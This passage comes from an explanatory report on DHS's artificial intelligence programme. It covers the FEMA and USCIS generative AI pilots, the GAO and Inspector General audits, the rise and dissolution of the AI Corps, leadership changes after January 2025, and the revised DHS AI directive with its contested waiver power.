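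FEMA chose communities in Region II, which includes New York, and Region VI, which includes Texas, because they differed from one another and were at different stages of planning. Local officials would take online training in AI and in writing prompts, then use PARC and other approved tools to draft parts of their plans. The tools drew on public FEMA documents and existing plans, and communities would add local demographic and environmental data. People would check the output. FEMA hoped that quicker drafting would leave communities more time to consult residents and work out how to reduce their risks.

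DHS reported modest results from the FEMA pilot. It said that helping users understand AI and getting feedback from communities were an important first step before adding generative AI to an existing process. FedScoop took this to mean that FEMA was still at a preliminary stage, which seems right. The published accounts don't give the number of communities that took part, the time they saved or the number of AI-assisted plans that FEMA approved.

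FEMA does not appear to have announced what happened to PARC after the first phase. Its fiscal year 2026 budget included $455,000 for AI in disaster recovery, according to GovWin IQ, but that money was for call centres, staff training, survivors' applications and fraud detection, not for continuing the planning pilot.

### Mock interviews for immigration officers

US Citizenship and Immigration Services built an application in which officers practised interviewing an AI system that played a person seeking refugee status or asylum. FEDagent reported that the agency hoped trainees would understand and remember more, make more accurate decisions and need less retraining.

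LLMs sometimes "hallucinate", or invent things, and this common weakness was part of their appeal. Michael Boyce, the director of the AI Corps, said at a conference in July 2024 that he wanted the simulated applicants to do this and to be "a little inaccurate". He explained that real interviews often go through an interpreter, and details get lost or don't fit together.

Boyce had a point, because an applicant who always gave clear and consistent answers would be poor preparation for the job. But officers also have to work out why an account is inconsistent. The applicant may be lying or have forgotten something, or the interpreter may have made a mistake. An LLM makes errors for different reasons, and practising on them could get trainees used to confusion without teaching them to find its cause. Experienced officers could test this by grading interviews by trainees who had and had not used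 the application. DHS does not appear to have published such a comparison.

This pilot received the most positive reviews. Officers praised the application, especially its ease of use and accessibility. At an IBM event in November 2024 that MeriTalk covered, an IBM executive called the pilot "probably by far the most successful" of the three. David Larrimore, who ran the technology directorate in Hysen's office, agreed and said the immigration agency was confident the tool would work for training in the long term. This is encouraging, but positive feedback doesn't establish that trainees learned more with the tool.

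The agency and DHS were then considering using generative AI to supplement other kinds of training. It is unclear whether they extended the application or kept using it after the pilot.

### What DHS published about the results

DHS announced on 30 October 2024 that it had "successfully tested" all three pilots. The news reports of the announcement contain no measured results, such as error rates, hours saved or trainees' scores. DHS described the testing as the end of a first phase, so success may have meant only that the tools worked well enough to justify further trials.

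The most useful criticism came from inside the department, from Larrimore, who told the IBM event that the hardest part had been recognising how poor DHS's own data was. He called the data "garbage" and said staff had worked very hard to make it usable by the LLMs. He did not say which pilot had the worst problem. His remarks suggest that better models alone would not have been enough, and that a component might need to spend much of its effort cleaning up old records.

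DHS (2025) released case studies from the pilots in a playbook for other public bodies on 7 January, less than two weeks before Trump revoked the order. Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025) lists seven lessons, most of them sensible management advice, such as winning the support of senior leaders, checking what technology is already available and listening to users. DHS also said it had put privacy and civil liberties specialists on the pilot teams.

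One lesson in the playbook, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, was that organisations should define success before deploying a tool and then track it with both quantitative and qualitative measures. DHS may have done this privately, but neither its press release on the playbook nor the news coverage gave any such measures for the pilots, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the $5 million was well spent.

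None of these accounts describes a role for the Directorate in the pilots. FEMA named DHS headquarters as its partner, the AI Corps helped the investigators, and Larrimore spoke about the results on behalf of the Chief Information Officer's organisation. Kusnezov may have had some oversight as co-chair of the AI Task Force, and "pilots and use cases" was one of the subjects for his working group's Action Plan. But there is no public evidence that the Directorate tested any of the three tools.

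The department's public AI inventory might eventually show what became of the pilots. DHS updated it in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that four uses had been retired since January. They were a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water, a Customs and Border Protection coding tool, and two Immigration and Customs Enforcement systems, one that scored the risk of noncitizens absconding and one that screened job applications. None of the four matches a roadmap pilot, but a pilot that ended in 2025 would not have been counted.

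## How well was the programme carried out, and what was left of it after January 2025?

Two federal watchdogs audited DHS's use of AI, one just before the roadmap came out and the other as the Biden administration was ending. Both found weaknesses in how the department tracked and checked its AI.

### The Government Accountability Office's audit

DHS has kept an inventory of its AI uses since 2022, as Executive Order 13960 (2020) requires of federal agencies. The inventory listed two uses in cybersecurity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024) that one of the two was not AI.

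The mislabelled tool was Automated Scoring and Feedback, which models cyber threats, according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024). DHS officials told the auditors about the mistake themselves. The department reviewed entries before adding them to the inventory, but it did not check whether each one was AI. Two entries are too few to estimate the inventory's error rate, though without that check, any of the other entries could also be wrong.

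GAO then examined the other tool, CISA's Automated PII Detection, which looks for personally identifiable information in cyber threat reports so that CISA doesn't share it unnecessarily. The auditors compared CISA's management of the tool with 11 practices from GAO's AI accountability framework. DHS had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. It had not adopted the other two, documenting where the data used to develop the tool came from and assessing whether that data was reliable.

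GAO made eight recommendations, one to the department's Chief Technology Officer, seven to the director of CISA and none to the Directorate. DHS agreed with all eight, and GAO lists them all as implemented, the last in January 2025. Each component now has an inventory manager who must confirm that its entries are accurate. CISA built a dashboard that shows analysts how many pieces of personal information the tool finds, how often it is wrong and how long the process takes.

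Most of the other fixes were new documents, one of which seems narrower than what GAO had asked for. GAO wanted to know where the data used to develop the tool came from. According to GAO's summary, CISA's document describes how outside partners send the agency threat reports, which the tool processes in daily use. GAO accepted the document anyway. CISA also wrote its own procedures for testing the tool. The roadmap had by then put the Directorate in charge of AI testing, but GAO describes no role for it in the fixes.

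### The Inspector General's audit

The Inspector General's audit examined whether DHS as a whole had developed and implemented policies to govern its growing use of AI. ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use* dates the audit's release to 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump revoked the order.

The auditors credited DHS with appointing a Chief AI Officer, issuing policies and setting up its task force and working groups. They mainly criticised it for never writing a plan to carry out the AI strategy it adopted in 2020. Without such a plan, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*, the department could not coordinate its AI programmes or properly report their progress.

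The plan had already been missing for more than two years when Mayorkas created the AI Task Force. The task force had not finished updating the strategy either, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. This criticism comes closest to the Directorate because Kusnezov co-chaired the task force. Press accounts of the audit do not mention the Directorate itself. Nextgov mentions a recommendation to the "Chief Technology Officer Directorate", but that was Larrimore's office, within the Chief Information Officer's organisation.

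The audit found other gaps:

- The Privacy Office had no formal way to decide which programmes needed a privacy compliance review, or to make sure that the reviews were finished. In 2024 it found several incomplete ones, including some on generative AI tools.
- The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had drafted a framework for assessing AI risks but had not completed it.
- DHS reported 13 AI uses at least a year late.
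- In approving commercial generative AI tools, DHS relied on the vendors' assessments of their own products and did little checking itself.

Independent testing, which the roadmap had assigned to the Directorate, could have helped with the last of these.

The Inspector General also found that DHS had no formal process for validating the data in its AI reports, although GAO had accepted the department's October 2024 guidance on that subject. The Inspector General may have done most of the audit before the guidance came out, or components may not yet have been following it.

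DHS agreed with all 20 of the Inspector General's recommendations. Several depended on the privacy and civil rights offices, and the auditors had blamed much of those offices' trouble on a lack of resources. Seven weeks later, Michigan Public's *Homeland Security makes cuts to civil rights and immigration oversight offices* (2025) reported that DHS was cutting jobs in its civil rights oversight divisions. The department was therefore reducing the staff it needed to carry out recommendations it had just accepted. It is unclear how many of the 20 DHS has completed.

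### The AI Corps

Mayorkas and Hysen started recruiting for the AI Corps in February 2024 with an event in Mountain View, California. They wanted to hire 50 specialists and modelled the corps on the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists who helped other agencies improve their systems.

Mayorkas said in April that DHS had received more than 3,000 applications for the AI Corps, Tech Newsday's *Department of Homeland Security starts its “AI Corps* reported. FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group* put the eventual total at more than 14,000, which is about 280 for each position.

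DHS announced the first 10 hires in June 2024. They included a former Google product manager who had worked on election misinformation at YouTube, a founder of healthcare start-ups that used conversational AI, and the former technology chief of the US Naval Observatory. Boyce, the corps's first director, had helped write the order's section on government use of generative AI. He had also run innovation and design in the part of the immigration agency that handles refugee and asylum cases, which may explain his interest in the mock-interview pilot.

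FedScoop reported in October 2024 that the corps had 31 members, which is the last firm count. FedScoop later reported that the corps had 50 positions at its height, but it is not clear whether DHS filled them all.

The corps was part of the Chief Information Officer's side of the department. Larrimore helped set it up, and Chris Kraft, his deputy, later led it. It helped build DHSChat, an internal chatbot that DHS launched for about 19,000 staff in December 2024, and worked on projects for several components. There is no public evidence that any member worked for the Directorate. One of the first 10 members, Stephen Quirolgico, had led research projects sponsored by DHS and other agencies, but the department did not name the DHS office involved.

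In April 2025, Nextgov's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure* cited a Federal News Network report that DHS, now under Secretary Kristi Noem, was looking to cut the corps. By March 2026, according to FedScoop, reports suggested that the team had disbanded and that DHS had reassigned the remaining members. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions, so the date and the number of people who left are unknown. DHS was losing technical staff generally, including more than 800 IT managers in 14 months.

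Kraft has since moved to the Secret Service, a DHS component, where he is recruiting a smaller AI team, starting with 10 members, that he says will be similar to the corps. He argues that a team inside a component is "much closer to the mission" than one that arrives from headquarters. That is plausible for the Secret Service, which can afford its own specialists. Smaller components may not be able to, and a central team gave them a way to share specialists.

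### Who has led AI at DHS since January 2025?

Hysen left in January 2025, and Larrimore took over the department's AI work. He had been Chief Technology Officer since August 2021, and DHS combined that job with the post of Chief AI Officer. He led about 150 employees and contractors in the two roles. His last day was 25 April 2025, about three months after he became head of AI.

It is unclear who next served as Chief AI Officer. According to MeriTalk, Kraft became acting Chief Technology Officer that April. If DHS kept the two posts together, he was also acting Chief AI Officer, but FedScoop's later summary of his career does not list that title at DHS headquarters. The post still exists and gained new powers in 2026, as described below, but the coverage of those powers does not name its holder.

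The department also got a new Chief Information Officer in March 2025, Antoine McCord, who had worked at the defence technology company Anduril. In August 2026, *DHS picks new CIO with deep DOGE roots* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Kyle Schutt would succeed him. Schutt had worked at several agencies for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. ProPublica had reported that Schutt was partly responsible for closing the department's civil rights office, one of the offices the Inspector General had wanted to strengthen.

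The Directorate had no Senate-confirmed head for much of 2025. Daniel Tamburello ran it in the meantime, and The Org's *U.S. Department of Homeland Security* lists him as the senior official performing the Under Secretary's duties. Trump's nominee, Pedro Allende, had his hearing on 24 July 2025 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Nominations of Pedro Allende, Sean Plankey, Christopher Fox, and Edward O’Connell*, 2026). Jamison (2026) reported that the Senate later confirmed him by 53 votes to 43. IDGA's *Honorable Pedro Allende* dates his arrival to December 2025.

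Allende had worked at DHS before running the Florida department that handles state purchasing and telecommunications. His background is closer to a Chief Information Officer's than Kusnezov's was, which could make it easier for him to work with the department's CIO office on AI. There is little public evidence yet of how he has approached AI.

### What did revoking the order cancel?

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development* (2025), a report on the Interior Department's use of AI, cites the later order by its title, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Revoking an executive order ends its instructions to agencies, but it does not repeal laws, withdraw finished reports or automatically cancel policies that a department has adopted for itself.

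The revocation had a fairly small immediate legal effect on DHS, because most of the order's deadlines had already passed. It mainly ended ongoing duties, such as the yearly stress tests of DNA screening. The AI inventory continued because it was based on the 2020 order.

The revocation did not cancel the Directorate's main AI assignment either, because the testbed and the working group came from the department's own roadmap. DHS could have continued both. But the roadmap set out plans for 2024, and the officials who had announced it were gone, so the new leadership could let the work lapse without revoking anything.

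Trump signed a second order in January 2025, Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to remove barriers to AI innovation. On 3 April the White House budget office issued two memoranda to carry it out, according to HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). M-25-21, which covers agencies' own use of AI, kept parts of the Biden-era system despite the revocation. Agencies still have Chief AI Officers and must still test "high-impact" AI, meaning systems with serious effects on people's rights or safety, before using it. Each agency must also publish a plan for following the memorandum, or state in writing that it does not use, and does not expect to use, the kind of AI it covers.

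The Commerce Department's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Epley, 2025) shows that the arrangements remained similar. Brian Epley signed it as both Chief Information Officer and Chief AI Officer, two jobs that Hysen had also held together at DHS.

### The department's own rules

DHS issued Directive 139-08 on the use and acquisition of AI in January 2025, days before the change of administration. It appears to be the permanent directive that the AI Policy Working Group was supposed to produce by August 2024. The new administration kept it, then revised it effective September 2026.

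Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, found the updated policy mostly similar to the earlier version. DHS kept the ban on improper large-scale surveillance and on improper predictions of people's emotions or future behaviour. It removed or edited passages on equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and now has to ensure only that it complies with them.

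The most disputed change allows the Chief AI Officer to waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objected that the officer could lift a ban indefinitely without telling Congress or the public, and without a check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thought a capable official could always write a justification.

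In September 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify possible criminal or fraudulent behaviour in advance. The agency said that any AI used under the contract would be subject to the directive, and that its own technology office would assess whether the use complied. There is no public sign that the Chief AI Officer has issued a waiver for this contract or any other, though the public might not find out if one were issued.

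DHS dropped other Biden-era policies without any instruction from the White House. In 2025 McCord told component technology offices to start restricting access to commercial tools such as ChatGPT and told staff to use internal ones, as CDO Magazine's *Homeland Security Restricts Employees from Using Commercial AI Systems* (2025) reported. He called the earlier guidance "outdated" and withdrew it, reversing the approach of Hysen's 2023 memorandum. McCord could tell staff to switch partly because DHSChat, which Hysen's organisation had built, was now available.

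### The Directorate in 2025 and 2026

The Directorate lost few people in the first round of cuts. DHS laid off more than 400 employees in one week of February 2025, 10 of whom worked at the Directorate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Security Axes Hundreds in Trump Federal Workforce Cuts* (2025). FEMA lost more than 200 and CISA more than 130. The department did not say whether any of the 10 worked on AI, and it was already planning further cuts.

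The Directorate also kept its formal role. In a statement on his confirmation, covered in HSToday's *Pedro Allende Confirmed as New Under Secretary of Science and Technology*, Allende called the Directorate "the primary engine" of the department's research, development, testing and evaluation. He is the Secretary's science adviser, as Kusnezov was.

It is harder to tell how much of the Directorate's work now concerns AI. The clearest sign that it still tests AI is the specialist's post in its fiscal year 2026 budget. In August 2025, GovWin IQ still advised companies wanting to contribute to AI at DHS to look at the Directorate's research grants and requests for proposals, and suggested that many of these would suit small businesses and start-ups.

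The revised directive may create more need for the Directorate's testing. It directs DHS to share its custom-built code and AI models across the department and the rest of the government. Bowman welcomed the possible gain in transparency, but warned that one component could adopt a model that had passed its privacy and civil rights review for a quite different mission. Each new use also needs its own accuracy test, because a model that reads scans of cargo containers well may do badly on passengers' luggage. The Directorate could run these tests for components that lack the staff, but Wilkinson's account of the directive describes no role for the Directorate.
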